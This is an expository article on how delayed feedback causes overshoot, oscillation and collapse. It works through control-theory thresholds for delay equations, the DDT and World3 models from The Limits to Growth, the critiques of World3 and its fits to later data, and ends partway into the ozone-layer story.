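# Overshoot and oscillation from delayed feedback in models of technology governance

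## How delay turns correction into overshoot and oscillation

Delayed feedback is a correction that takes effect some time after the change that prompted it. Thermostats, central banks and safety regulators all act on measurements that are out of date by the time the correction takes effect. This lag can make the corrected quantity overshoot its target or oscillate around it. The quantity can also collapse if the target is a limit that overuse damages. Engineers use control theory, the study of how to steer machines using measurements, to work out when each of these happens in systems with known equations. Researchers in system dynamics do similar work on firms, economies and ecosystems, mostly by computer simulation. Jay Forrester founded system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s, after he traced a three-year cycle in employment at General Electric's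 appliance plants to the company's own hiring and layoff decisions.

In models of technology governance, a regulator plays the role of the thermostat. As a technology spreads or grows more powerful, harm or risk rises, and rules follow after people have measured the harm, argued about it and passed a law. Modellers have applied this idea to long-lived pesticides, law enforcement and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

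### A shower with a long pipe

A shower whose hot water arrives late has every part that these models need. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as a population or a body of rules, and a flow is the rate at which it rises or falls. The setting of the hot tap is a stock, because it stays where the bather last left it, and turning the tap is the flow. When a stock affects its own flow, the two form a loop. In a reinforcing loop, growth produces more growth, as when a larger population has more births. In a balancing loop, a departure from a goal produces a push back towards it. A bather who turns the tap up when the water is cold and down when it is hot creates a balancing loop.

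Two numbers describe that loop. The delay, τ, is the time between a change in a quantity and when its correction takes effect. For the shower, it is the length of the pipe divided by the speed of the water, so ten metres of pipe at one metre per second gives a delay of ten seconds. The gain, k, is how strongly the correction responds to a departure from the goal. If the water feels 10 degrees too cold, a bather with a gain of 0.1 per second turns the tap fast enough to warm the mix by one degree per second.

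Peet (2018), in *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, writes the shower as an equation. Let x be the difference between the water's temperature at the shower head and the temperature the bather wants. Then

x'(t) = −k x(t−τ)

The left side is the rate at which the temperature is changing now, and the right side is a correction based on the error τ seconds ago. Without the delay, any positive gain brings the error to zero, and a higher gain does so faster. Peet concludes that with the delay, a sufficiently impatient bather will always get scalded. The temperature at the shower head is a poor guide to the state of the system because the pipe holds ten seconds' worth of corrections that the bather cannot yet feel.

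Donella Meadows, who learned system dynamics from Forrester, describes an extreme case of delayed feedback in her essay *Places to Intervene in a System* (Nonprofit Quarterly). At an old London hotel where she stayed, the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, and its temperature swung from hot to cold and back.

### Four ways to meet a limit

The shower example has a goal but no growth, whereas most of the quantities that worry governments grow. Growth adds a reinforcing loop, described by the growth rate p, the exponential rate at which the quantity grows when uncorrected. The doubling time is 0.693/p. Meadows (2009), in *Thinking in Systems*, points out that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, so any such growth must also involve at least one balancing loop, even if that loop is not yet limiting it.

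When a limit begins to slow growth, the result depends on timing and can take four forms. Growth may slow early enough for a smooth approach to the limit. It may overshoot, which means going past a limit or goal before the correction takes hold, then fall back and settle. It may keep swinging above and below the limit in a sustained oscillation. Or the overshoot may damage the limit itself, so that the quantity ends up below the level that was first sustainable. This last pattern is called overshoot and collapse, and it made the World3 computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* famous.

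Meadows simulates two industries that differ mainly in whether the resource they depend on can renew itself. In the fishing model, the fleet grows by 5 per cent a year while it can. Fish breed faster for a while as their numbers fall. Eventually too few remain, so catches become expensive, profits fall and investment stops. In one run, the harvest rises slightly too far and then levels off because the fish stock replenishes itself. The other model has an oil company whose field would last 200 years at the initial rate of extraction. Its capital also grows by 5 per cent a year. Extraction peaks at about year 40, and by year 50 the income no longer covers the upkeep of the equipment. Doubling the size of the field delays the peak by only about 14 years, which is the time the capital takes to double.

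### The simplest delayed correction

The shower equation is simple enough to solve completely, and it produces every behavior covered here except collapse. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) sets out its regimes, which depend only on the product kτ. When kτ is at or below 1/e (about 0.37), the error shrinks without changing sign. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the error oscillates, but the oscillation is damped and dies away. At exactly π/2 the swings repeat unchanged, and above π/2 each swing is wider than the last. The delay at which kτ reaches π/2 is called the critical delay, beyond which the balancing loop no longer settles.

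Both boundaries come from the same trick. Suppose the error has the form e^(λt), where λ is a number still to be found. If λ is negative the error shrinks, and if it is a complex number the error swings. Substituting this form into the shower equation gives

λ = −k e^(−λτ)

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives the 1/e boundary from this line with elementary calculus. Multiplying both sides by τ and writing z for λτ turns the condition into z e^z = −kτ. The lowest value of z e^z is −1/e, at z = −1, so if kτ exceeds 1/e, no real z satisfies the condition and every solution oscillates. At kτ = 1/e exactly, λ equals −1/τ, which Wang shows is the fastest possible decay without oscillation. A bather with a ten-second pipe can therefore shrink the error by a factor of at most about 2.7 every ten seconds without oscillation. Wang notes that the same condition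 appears in how houseflies and tiger beetles steer after moving targets.

For the π/2 boundary, consider a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Its λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω, where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per unit of time. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, uses the following steps for a model of enforcement:

1. Substitute iω for λ, which gives iω = −k(cos ωτ − i sin ωτ).
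2. The left side has no real part, so cos ωτ must be zero. That first happens at ωτ = π/2.
3. The imaginary parts give ω = k sin ωτ. Since the sine of π/2 is 1, ω equals k.
4. Put k for ω in step 2, and the boundary is kτ = π/2.

Since ω = π/(2τ), a full swing takes 2π/ω = 4τ. The correction therefore arrives a quarter of a swing late, so it is strongest when the water passes through the right temperature and needs no correction.

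The ten-second pipe illustrates these regimes when the water starts 10 degrees too cold. Times here are counted from the moment the first corrected water reaches the bather. With a gain of 0.1 per second, kτ is 1. The temperature is exactly right after ten seconds, but the pipe already holds water up to 5 degrees too hot, which arrives over the next ten seconds. The temperature then swings to 2.4 degrees too cold at about 43 seconds, and each swing is a little under half the size of the one before. With a gain of 0.2, kτ is 2, and the water goes from 10 degrees too cold to 15 too hot and then 21 too cold. With a gain of 0.037, the temperature never overshoots. It also settles to within one degree of the right temperature sooner, after about 36 seconds, compared with about 70 for a gain of 0.1.

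Meadows reports the same result for a car dealer who keeps a stock of cars and orders more from a factory that delivers after a delay. After a step increase in sales, the dealer's inventory starts to oscillate. Averaging sales over two days instead of five, to notice the change sooner, leaves the oscillations about the same or slightly worse. Correcting shortfalls in two days instead of three makes the oscillations much worse, while taking six days damps them strongly. Meadows calls this a change in the dealer's response delay, but in the shower equation it is a change of gain, because a dealer who corrects a shortfall in two days orders half of it each day, and one who takes six days orders a sixth. The factory's delivery time, which the dealer cannot alter, is the delay that drives the oscillation.

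In the shower equation, a low enough gain prevents overshoot however long the delay, and the only drawback is slower correction. In the London hotel, where the delay was one minute, a bather who corrected no more than about 37 per cent of the felt error per minute would have stood in cool water for a while and then been comfortable.

The equation also covers growth towards a limit, with one change of reading. Let a quantity grow at rate p when it is small, and let the growth slow as the quantity nears a limit K, except that the slowing reflects the level one delay ago:

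x'(t) = p x(t) [1 − x(t−τ)/K]

Close to K, the fractional departure from the limit obeys the shower equation, with the growth rate p as the gain. If the brake lags by less than about half a doubling time, the approach is smooth. A lag between half a doubling time and about 2.3 doubling times produces overshoot and damped swings. With longer lags the swings persist, but they do not keep widening as they would in the shower equation, because the quantity cannot fall below zero and takes time to grow back. Itkin proves that swings in the enforcement model also stay bounded just past the boundary. To produce collapse, the equation would need a second stock, with K itself falling while x is above it.

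### A quantity that grows by itself

In that last equation a surplus above the limit does not feed on itself, because growth per head is zero at the limit. Many corrections face something harder. Imagine a pond in which algae double every week, and a keeper who clears exactly as much as grows. One extra tonne upsets the balance: the additional growth outruns the clearing, and the surplus doubles every week. So the keeper sends samples to a laboratory and changes the rate of clearing in proportion to the surplus in the latest result, which is τ weeks old. If x is the surplus, then

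x'(t) = p x(t) − k x(t−τ)

The lower bound on the gain k is p, the value at which the surplus can stay constant. If k is below p, clearing never catches up with growth, whatever the delay. Deriving the upper bound on the gain and the limit on the delay takes a few more steps.

Substituting x(t) = e^(pt) y(t) for the surplus cancels the growth term, so y obeys the shower equation with gain k e^(−pτ). As already shown, errors in that equation can shrink no faster than at the rate 1/τ, so the surplus in the pond can shrink no faster than at the rate 1/τ − p. If pτ is 1 or more, this limit is zero or negative and no gain can stabilise the pond. The delay must therefore be shorter than 1/p. Since the doubling time is 0.693/p, that is 1.44 doubling times, or about ten days for the algae that double weekly.

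Even below that limit, the keeper has to choose the gain carefully. Setting λ = iω as before gives p = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ. Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan ωτ = ω/p, which has to be solved numerically for ω. The surplus settles only if the gain is below √(p² + ω²), and it swings once the gain exceeds a lower threshold, e^(pτ−1)/τ.

| pτ | Delay in doubling times | Growth during one delay | Highest gain without swings | Highest gain that settles |
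|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | ×1.22 | 2.2p | 7.2p |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | ×1.65 | 1.2p | 2.5p |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | ×2.23 | 1.02p | 1.4p |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | ×2.72 | none | none |

If the laboratory takes one week, the keeper must clear between 0.69 and 1.16 extra tonnes a week for every tonne of surplus. If it takes ten days, the workable range is only about 1.5 per cent wide, too narrow for any real keeper to hit. Correcting more cautiously, which fixes the slow shower, fails here because a gain below p lets the surplus keep growing. A ten-day delay is too long to manage in practice for this pond, though it would be short for a forest. In the version of the essay on the AYE Conference site, Meadows makes the general point that a delay is critical relative to the rates of change in whatever the loop is trying to control.

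### Responding to the trend

The keeper has more information than the latest surplus. Two successive results also show how fast the surplus is rising, and clearing can respond to that as well. Call the strength of the response to the trend d:

x'(t) = p x(t) − k x(t−τ) − d x'(t−τ)

The trial solution e^(λt) now gives λ = p − (k + dλ) e^(−λτ). The longest tolerable delay goes with the gentlest workable gain, just above p, and there the dangerous solutions change slowly, so λ is small. For small λ the exponential is close to 1 − λτ, and the condition reduces to

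λ (1 + d − kτ) = p − k

The right side is slightly negative, so λ is negative and the surplus shrinks only if the bracket is positive. With k close to p, that requires pτ < 1 + d. With no response to the trend, d is zero and the limit on pτ is 1, as before. A d of 0.5 raises the limit to 1.5, which is a delay of about 15 days for the pond.

The strength d must stay below 1. When the surplus jolts suddenly, the correction produces a jolt in the opposite direction one delay later, d times as large. That jolt produces another after a further delay, and so on. If d is greater than 1, these jolts grow, however short the delay. *A numerical approach to the co-design of PID controllers and low-pass filters* (2026) makes this point about PID controllers, the standard industrial kind, which respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its trend. The paper's remedy is to smooth the trend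 signal before the controller acts on it. In one worked example, a smoothed controller tolerated a delay of less than 0.007 time units, and a redesign with heavier smoothing tolerated about 0.85. Smoothing adds its own lag, but it helps because it keeps the controller from reacting to every jolt.

As d approaches 1, the limit on pτ approaches 2, which is a delay of 2.9 doubling times. More complex rules of the same general type do no better. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, considered every linear time-invariant controller, meaning any rule that weighs present and past readings in fixed proportions. They required a single rule to work at every delay from zero up to some maximum. If the quantity grows by itself at rate p, that maximum cannot exceed 2/p, and some rules come arbitrarily close to it when this growth is the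 only obstacle. There is no maximum if the quantity does not grow by itself, as in the shower.

There are two exceptions. Middleton and Miller cite earlier proofs that rules which vary over time can tolerate any delay. An operator who knows the delay exactly and tracks every correction that has yet to take effect can also act on a forecast, made by scaling up the latest reading by the growth expected during the delay and then adjusting for those pending corrections. In principle this works at any delay, but the forecast multiplies every error in the reading by the same growth factor, e^(pτ), and a small mistake about p or τ adds further error.

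*Feedback Fundamentals*, a Lund University lecture by Åström (2020), gives a lower bound on the damage an unavoidable delay does. Feedback that suppresses some disturbances amplifies others, and engineers call the worst amplification the maximum sensitivity. For a quantity that grows at rate p behind a delay τ, this sensitivity is at least e^(pτ), the factor by which the quantity grows during one delay. If the delay equals one doubling time, feedback at least doubles some disturbances. At the theoretical limit of pτ = 2, the factor is 7.4. Middleton and Miller say that their near-limit controller is not meant for practical use.

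Åström himself uses a far stricter limit, pτ below about 0.33, which corresponds to a delay of just under half a doubling time. His example is a stick balanced upright, which falls faster the shorter it is. A person's nervous system takes about 0.07 seconds to react, so by this criterion a person can reliably balance only sticks longer than about half a metre. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a stick of 4 centimetres. Outside engineering, 0.33 is probably a better guide than 1 or 2, because social quantities are harder to measure accurately than the motion of a stick.

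*PID Control Design for First-Order Delay Systems via MID Pole Placement* studies PID control of quantities that grow on their own and finds a trade-off between tolerating delay and following a target closely.

### Delays spread over time, and loops with no fixed delay

All of this assumes a fixed delay, in which nothing happens for τ and then the whole correction arrives at once. A law that takes effect on a set date is like that. Often the delay is spread out instead: some firms comply within weeks, others after years, and a regulator's picture of the industry catches up gradually. The simplest spread-out delay is exponential. The bather, say, acts on a running impression z of the temperature error, and the impression closes in on the true error over an average time T:

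x'(t) = −k z(t)
z'(t) = [x(t) − z(t)]/T

The model here has only two stocks, the water's temperature error and the bather's impression of it, and each changes according to present values alone. Yet the pair can oscillate. The trial solution gives λ² + λ/T + k/T = 0. The roots are complex, and the pair oscillates, when kT exceeds 1/4, a threshold Haskovec cites in another form. A spread-out delay therefore starts the swings at a lower kT than a fixed delay, for which the threshold is 0.37. But the swings always die away, whatever the gain, because all the coefficients in the quadratic are positive.

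Real delays usually lie between the extremes. A correction may pass through several such stages, as a complaint might pass from an inspector to an agency to a ministry. If the total average delay T stays the same, the loop becomes unstable at kT = 4 with two equal stages, at 2.67 with three and at 1.79 with ten. As the number of stages rises, the threshold falls towards the 1.57 of a fixed delay. Two institutions with the same average delay can therefore behave quite differently, because the threshold also depends on how many stages the delay is spread across.

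Two stocks can also oscillate when everybody acts on perfectly fresh information. Suppose legislators add rules for as long as harm is above a tolerated level and repeal them for as long as it is below. Let H be harm above the tolerated level, and R the body of rules beyond what would hold harm steady:

H'(t) = −b R(t)
R'(t) = a H(t)

When harm falls back to the tolerated level, rule-making stops, but the rules are then at their peak, so harm keeps falling. Repeal begins, and by the time harm has climbed back to the tolerated level, too few rules remain to hold it there. The cycle repeats unchanged with a period of 2π/√(ab). If each unit of harm adds one unit of rules a year, and each unit of rules lowers harm by a quarter of a unit a year, a full cycle takes about twelve and a half years. The stock of rules acts like a delay because it reflects past harm. If rules also lapse on their own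 at a rate proportional to their number, the swings shrink over time.

Self-growth restores the hard limit on delay even in the two-stock shower. If a term p x(t) is added to the equation for x, the loop settles only if k is greater than p and pT is less than 1. The gain no longer has an upper bound, so a keeper who acts on a gradually updated impression of the pond can respond as strongly as the equipment allows. But the average delay, T, must still be less than 1.44 doubling times.

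## The Limits to Growth studies: DDT, World3 and the ozone layer

In 1971 Jørgen Randers and Dennis Meadows, who worked in system dynamics at MIT, built a computer model of the pesticide DDT. People were then releasing about 100,000 tonnes of it a year. Some of the sprayed DDT evaporated and travelled long distances before settling on land or in the ocean. In the ocean, plankton took it up, fish ate the plankton, and people ate some of the fish. Each step took time, and at each one some of the DDT broke down, some returned to the sea and some became concentrated in living tissue.

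Randers and Meadows gave the model the actual rate of DDT use from 1940 to 1970, then assumed that use would fall gradually to zero by 2000. DDT in soil peaks soon after use begins to fall. DDT in fish keeps rising for 11 years and returns to its 1970 level only in 1995, when use would already be down by five-sixths if it fell evenly. DDT in fish-eating birds and in people would lag further behind.

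This run contains no feedback, because the phase-out follows a fixed timetable. The lag comes from a chain of stocks, each of which rises as long as its inflow exceeds its outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking. When spraying begins to fall, the soil, air and sea still hold DDT from earlier years, which continues to reach the fish, much as the shower pipe in the previous section kept delivering water at the old temperature after the bather had tried to correct it.

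Meadows and Randers reported the DDT run a year later in *The Limits to Growth*, which they wrote with Donella Meadows and William Behrens. The four concluded that if a pollutant's harm appears long after its release, relief will take just as long to appear after the pollutant is controlled. A regulator who waits to detect harm before acting will therefore probably see the problem get much worse before it improves.

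As a rough calculation, suppose that harm today is proportional to releases τ years ago, and that releases grow at rate p. When harm reaches the tolerated level, releases are already e^(pτ) times those that caused it, so even if the regulator freezes releases that day, harm will climb to e^(pτ) times the tolerated level. For a pollutant whose use doubles every ten years and which takes twenty years to do damage, the factor is four. To keep harm from exceeding the tolerated level, the regulator would have had to freeze releases twenty years earlier, when harm was a quarter of that level.

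### World3

The MIT team that modelled DDT also developed World3 from Forrester's earlier world models. World3 simulated five global quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which becomes new factories. Deaths and the wearing out of capital form the two matching balancing loops. Most of the interesting results come from links between the sectors:

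- Farms need tractors, irrigation and fertiliser, all of which come from industry. When food per person falls, the death rate rises.
- Each unit of industrial output uses up some of the non-renewable resources. As reserves shrink, the same amount of metal or fuel takes more capital to extract.
- Industry and farming both pollute, and pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.
- Rising wealth lowers the number of children people want, though in the model this takes a generation or two.

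The last link is one of several with a delay. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age. Some carcinogens take up to twenty years to cause illness. Capital takes time to move between sectors when needs change.

World3 is a very coarse model. It has one world population, one resource that stands for every metal and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants. Some of its links rest on good data and others on guesses. The team had almost no global figures for the effect of pollution on life expectancy. They tried several curves, found that the choice did not substantially change the overall pattern, and settled on one in which pollution at ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect and pollution at a hundred times that level has a large effect. They defended the model's coarseness by comparing its predictions to those about a thrown ball. Anyone can predict that the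 ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where and when it lands takes much more information. They built World3 to find out which of the four ways of meeting a limit was most likely for the world as a whole.

### The runs

In the team's standard run, people keep behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, as it did in reality, and in 1970 about 95 per cent of the resources that existed in 1900 are still in the ground. Depletion then accelerates. Mining poorer ores and drilling deeper wells takes more and more capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories. Once investment falls below depreciation, industry shrinks, and so do the farms and hospitals that depend on its products. Population keeps rising for a time because of its age structure, until a lack of food and medical care pushes up the death rate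 and growth ends, well before 2100.

The standard run assumes that in 1970 the world had a 250-year supply of resources at the 1970 rate of use. Such a supply runs out much sooner if use grows exponentially. *A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows's summary of the 2004 edition of the book, gives an average doubling time of 19 years for world industrial output between 1930 and 2000. If resource use doubled at that pace, a 250-year supply would last about 63 years and a 500-year supply about 81. As with the oil field in the previous section, doubling the supply adds only about one doubling time. In the 2004 version of the model, doubling resources lets industry grow for about 20 more years.

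In the 1972 version, the run with doubled resources still ends in collapse, now because of pollution. Industry grows larger before resources run short, and it releases pollutants faster than the environment can break them down. The team then added one technology after another, and each time growth continued until it reached another limit.

| Change to the standard run | What happens |
|---|---|
| Resources doubled | Collapse from pollution |
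| Resources doubled, and use of new raw material per unit of output cut to a quarter | Collapse from pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Collapse from food shortage when arable land runs out |
| The same, with farm yields doubled | Collapse from pollution |
| Perfect voluntary birth control in place of higher yields | Food crisis one or two decades later |
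| All of these together | Resources, food and pollution all fail before 2100 |
| Population held constant from 1975, with no new technology | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Population held constant from 1975 and capital from 1985, with no new technology | No sudden collapse, but a slow decline as resources run down |
| Population and capital held constant, with new technology and a shift towards services | Stable to 2100 |
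| Two-child families by choice and steady output per person, with the same technology | Stable to 2100, with more people and less for each |
| The same policies, begun in 2000 instead of 1975 | Food and resource shortages before 2100 |

The run with doubled farm yields shows why the technologies fail. Pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter of its earlier level, but removing so many other constraints lets industrial output grow fourfold, which cancels the reduction. A one-time cut of this size offsets two doublings of output, which take 38 years at the pace above, and output then keeps growing.

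Holding population constant has a similar side effect. With fewer people to feed, more output goes into investment, so industry grows faster and exhausts its resources. Only the runs that stop both reinforcing loops avoid collapse, and to stay stable they must also reduce resource use and pollution. In the stable run, world average income is about three times its 1970 level, or roughly half the American average at the time.

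### What delay contributes, and what depletion contributes

The MIT team blamed overshoot mainly on delay. They compared the world to a driver, who copes well enough with the short lag between seeing the road and braking. If the driver is blindfolded and has to rely on a passenger's directions, the lag becomes much longer, and the only safe response is to slow down. The team concluded that delays have serious effects only when a system is changing rapidly. In a slowly growing world, people could introduce a policy gradually and see its results before they needed another.

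The London hotel shower is an exception to that lesson. Nothing was growing, but the temperature still swung because the corrections were too strong given the delay.

In the 2004 edition the authors gave a fuller account. Meadows and colleagues name three causes that they find in every overshoot, from the personal to the planetary:

1. Something is growing, accelerating or changing quickly.
2. There is a limit beyond which it cannot safely go.
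3. There is a delay or a mistake in perceiving the limit or in responding to it.

The Limits to Growth studies attribute the delay to several sources. Officials may be inattentive, they may work from faulty data or a false theory, or somebody may be deliberately misleading them. Even when everybody understands the problem perfectly, the system may have too much momentum to stop. Population has this last kind of delay. According to the 1972 book, it can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below replacement level, because so many young people have yet to have children.

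These three causes explain overshoot but not collapse, which also requires a limit that overuse can damage or use up. Comparing some of World3's runs helps separate the effects of delay and depletion.

In the run where population and capital stay constant without new technology, delays have little effect because nothing is growing. Resources still run down, and industrial output gradually declines with them. In the run where families choose to have two children, new technology makes depletion very slow, but the age structure still delays the end of population growth. Population climbs well above the level it reaches when births equal deaths from the start, and everybody ends up with less, but there is no collapse. Starting the same policies in 2000 combines depletion with delay. During the 25 years of waiting, the world uses about as many resources as it would have used in the 125 years from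 1975 to 2100 under the earlier start, and it can then no longer reach a stable state.

A simple example shows how the two effects multiply. Suppose the catch from a fishing ground doubles every 19 years, and nobody notices when it passes the sustainable level. If the fleet cuts back 10 years later, the excess catch equals about two years of sustainable catch. If it cuts back after 20 years, the excess equals about nine and a half years. Doubling the delay more than quadruples the excess because the fleet spends more years above the sustainable level and moves further above it each year. Now suppose that each excess equal to one year's sustainable catch permanently lowers the sustainable level by 3 per cent. The 10-year delay then lowers it by at least 6 per cent, and the 20-year delay by at least 28 per cent. If the fish recover completely, neither delay lowers it permanently.

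Non-renewable resources are an extreme case, because no positive rate of use can be sustained forever. Even a society with perfect information and instant reactions could only deplete them more slowly or find substitutes. Prompt reactions make much more difference when the limit is renewable. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) sets out a minimal model of resources and waste that always settles at an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that growth responds instantly to waste, and a delay in that response may destabilise the equilibrium.

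World3's standard run also has no regulator, so nobody sees a limit coming and decides to slow down. Growth stops because people die sooner and factories wear out. These are also balancing loops, but they work through damage. The MIT team knew this was unrealistic. They expected values and habits to change greatly once population and income began to fall, but they did not know how to model that, and they said the model was valid only up to the point in each run where growth ends and collapse begins.

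### Data, technology and sensitive parameters

Economists attacked the world models almost at once. William Nordhaus (1973) objected that no relationship in Forrester's model came from data or empirical studies. The title of his critique, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, refers to Forrester's 1971 book, so its direct target was World3's simpler predecessor. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, treats it as a criticism of World3 and gives the reply that Forrester and two colleagues made in 1974. They said the modellers had used historical data to set the model's numerical values but had not fitted the whole model to data with economists' statistical methods. They also accused Nordhaus of examining equations one at a time, which misses the feedback between them.

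The reply answers the claim that there was no data at all, but it is a weaker defense of the model's least certain equations. Including a guessed equation in a feedback loop doesn't make it more reliable, and the team itself said that World3's curve relating pollution to life expectancy was a guess.

In 1973, a group including Sam Cole and Christopher Freeman published a book-length critique known as *Models of Doom*. Branderhorst reports that they found the model technically inadequate and thought it made too little allowance for human ingenuity. Branderhorst replies that they judged it by the standards of linear modelling, which do not suit a model built from feedback, and that several runs already included very optimistic assumptions about technology.

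The second part of that reply is only partly convincing. The 1972 technologies were mostly single improvements, such as cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level in 1975. Technology that keeps improving is a different assumption, because it can offset growth indefinitely if it improves at the same rate. The 2004 edition includes a run, usually called "comprehensive technology", that makes this more optimistic assumption. According to Meadows and colleagues, it ends with a stable population of under eight billion and welfare at roughly its 2000 level. Industrial output declines from about 2040 because the technologies cost so much, but nothing collapses. The critics were therefore right that assumptions about technology affect the basic pattern, although fast progress alone did not let growth in the model continue, as the modellers had argued.

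Other economists, including Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow, objected that World3 lacked prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less or look for substitutes long before it runs out. If prices rise in anticipation of scarcity, the feedback delay is shorter. Branderhorst answers that prices still leave out much of the social cost of pollution and depletion, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies equal 6.5 per cent of world output. This answer works well for pollution, which usually has no price unless a government imposes one, but less well for metals and oil, which already have market prices.

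The most precise criticism of World3 was that small changes to its parameters could change its results greatly. Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) found that changing three parameters by 10 per cent each in 1975 prevented the population collapse. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, identify the three as the amount of capital needed per unit of output, the average lifetime of capital and the share of output that people consume.

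The capital needed per unit of output, the lifetime of capital and the share of output consumed all affect how fast capital grows. That growth is a small difference between two larger numbers, investment and depreciation. If three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, capital lasts 14 years, people consume 43 per cent of output and industry reinvests a third, capital grows by 1/9 − 1/14, or about 4 per cent a year. If production then needs a tenth more capital, capital wears out a tenth sooner and people consume a tenth more at the expense of investment, growth falls to about 0.9 per cent a year and the doubling time rises from about 17 years to about 80. This matters because the MIT team had itself said that slow growth makes delays harmless.

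*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) gives a harsher reading, in which the modellers had to "tune" sensitive parameters to get their published results. Branderhorst, however, cites a 2013 paper by the Australian researcher Graham Turner, who reran the tests. Turner confirmed that the model could be sensitive but found that the changes did not remove the overshoot and collapse pattern. His result conflicts with the original finding, unless slower growth had only postponed the collapse.

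To test the model more broadly, Heath and colleagues rewrote World3 in a modern programming language and ran it one million times, drawing every parameter at random from a range based on the quality of the original data. They assigned a standard deviation of 15 to 20 per cent to parameters that rested on intuition or a single source. The standard deviation of population reached about 1.5 billion, compared with a peak of about 7 billion in the standard run, but they report that more than 95 per cent of the runs had nearly the same shape. In a sample of 100 population curves, two rose slowly throughout, with no fall in the 21st century.

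If that figure is right, the team did not need careful tuning to produce a collapse. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because Heath and colleagues infer the common shape partly from percentile curves, which join points from different runs. They also drew each parameter independently and held it fixed for the whole run. That suits a quantity that nobody knows exactly, but it suits the share of output that people consume much less well, because a government can deliberately change that share and several other parameters at the same time. Policy consists of such deliberate changes, which are rare in a random sample.

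Randomizing the parameters also doesn't change the model's structure. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes some form of collapse nearly certain. Adding one would make a stable future more likely but would not guarantee it. Hayes (2012) worked through the model's 150 equations and was no more confident in its predictive power afterwards. The disagreement continues. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports both doubts about the robustness of such long-term predictions and the supporters' reply that most runs collapse under varying assumptions.

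### Comparing the model with fifty years of data

Several researchers have checked World3 against what happened after 1972. Turner did so in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that the world was following the standard run more closely than the runs with comprehensive technology or a stabilised world. Branderhorst repeated the comparison in a thesis, using the 2004 model and data available in 2019, and published a version of it in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington.

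The comparison covers ten variables, including population, food per person, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. Branderhorst set them against four runs: business as usual, the same with doubled resources, comprehensive technology, and a stabilised world. Branderhorst used substitutes for variables that had no direct real-world measure, such as carbon dioxide and plastics for pollution. A run counted as a close fit for a variable if it came closer than the others and passed two tests. The first test required the latest value to lie within about 20 per cent of the data and its rate of change within about 50 per cent. The second required an average error of no more than about 20 per cent over the whole period. Ties counted for every run involved.

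| Run in the 2004 model | Variables for which it fitted best | What happens later in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 4 | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | 6 | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | 7 | Decline without collapse |
| Stabilised world | 3 | Stable population and high welfare |

Every run failed on the same two variables. One was the death rate, which every run had rising by then, although the real rate was not. The results also depend partly on judgement, since Branderhorst counted two runs as fitting industrial output even though their rates of change differed from the data by 62 and 64 per cent.

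This comparison gives some reason to doubt that the world was on the stabilised path. It gives almost no evidence about whether a collapse is coming, because the runs with the most matches differ in whether one occurs. Branderhorst makes the same point, noting that the runs separate clearly only after 2020 and that a few more years of data could change the ranking.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the 2004 model's parameters step by step to fit the historical data better, rather than comparing the data with published runs. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later than before. The largest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry.

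A good fit before the peak is much easier to achieve than it sounds. Heath and colleagues note that a plain exponential curve, which has no peak, would match population and industrial output to date just as well. Whether a fit counts as good also depends on the tolerance allowed. If one quantity grows exponentially forever and another starts the same way but levels off smoothly at a limit, they stay within 20 per cent of each other until the second has reached about a fifth of its limit. Telling a smooth levelling-off from an overshoot takes longer still, because they differ mainly near the limit.

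Some parts of World3 have no visible effect until late in a run. In the 1972 version, pollution hardly affects life expectancy until it is more than ten times its 1970 level, after which the effect steepens. Data from years with less pollution cannot show whether the steep part of this curve is right, yet that part helps to drive the pollution collapses. Recalibration can correct the growth rates, but most of the decline still comes from the structure that the modellers chose. Heath and colleagues conclude that the only way to begin validating the standard run would be to observe a collapse, when it would be too late to avoid it.

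Past data can still be evidence against World3. In a comparison with data to about 2016, world population was about 11 per cent above the standard run, and far more non-renewable resources remained than the run projected. Randers, one of the original modellers, accepted in 2000 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and came to regard pollution, above all greenhouse gases, as the more likely limit on growth.

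### The ozone layer

Governments have dealt with at least one global pollutant whose delays resemble those of DDT. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Amendments in the 1990s changed that requirement to a phase-out.

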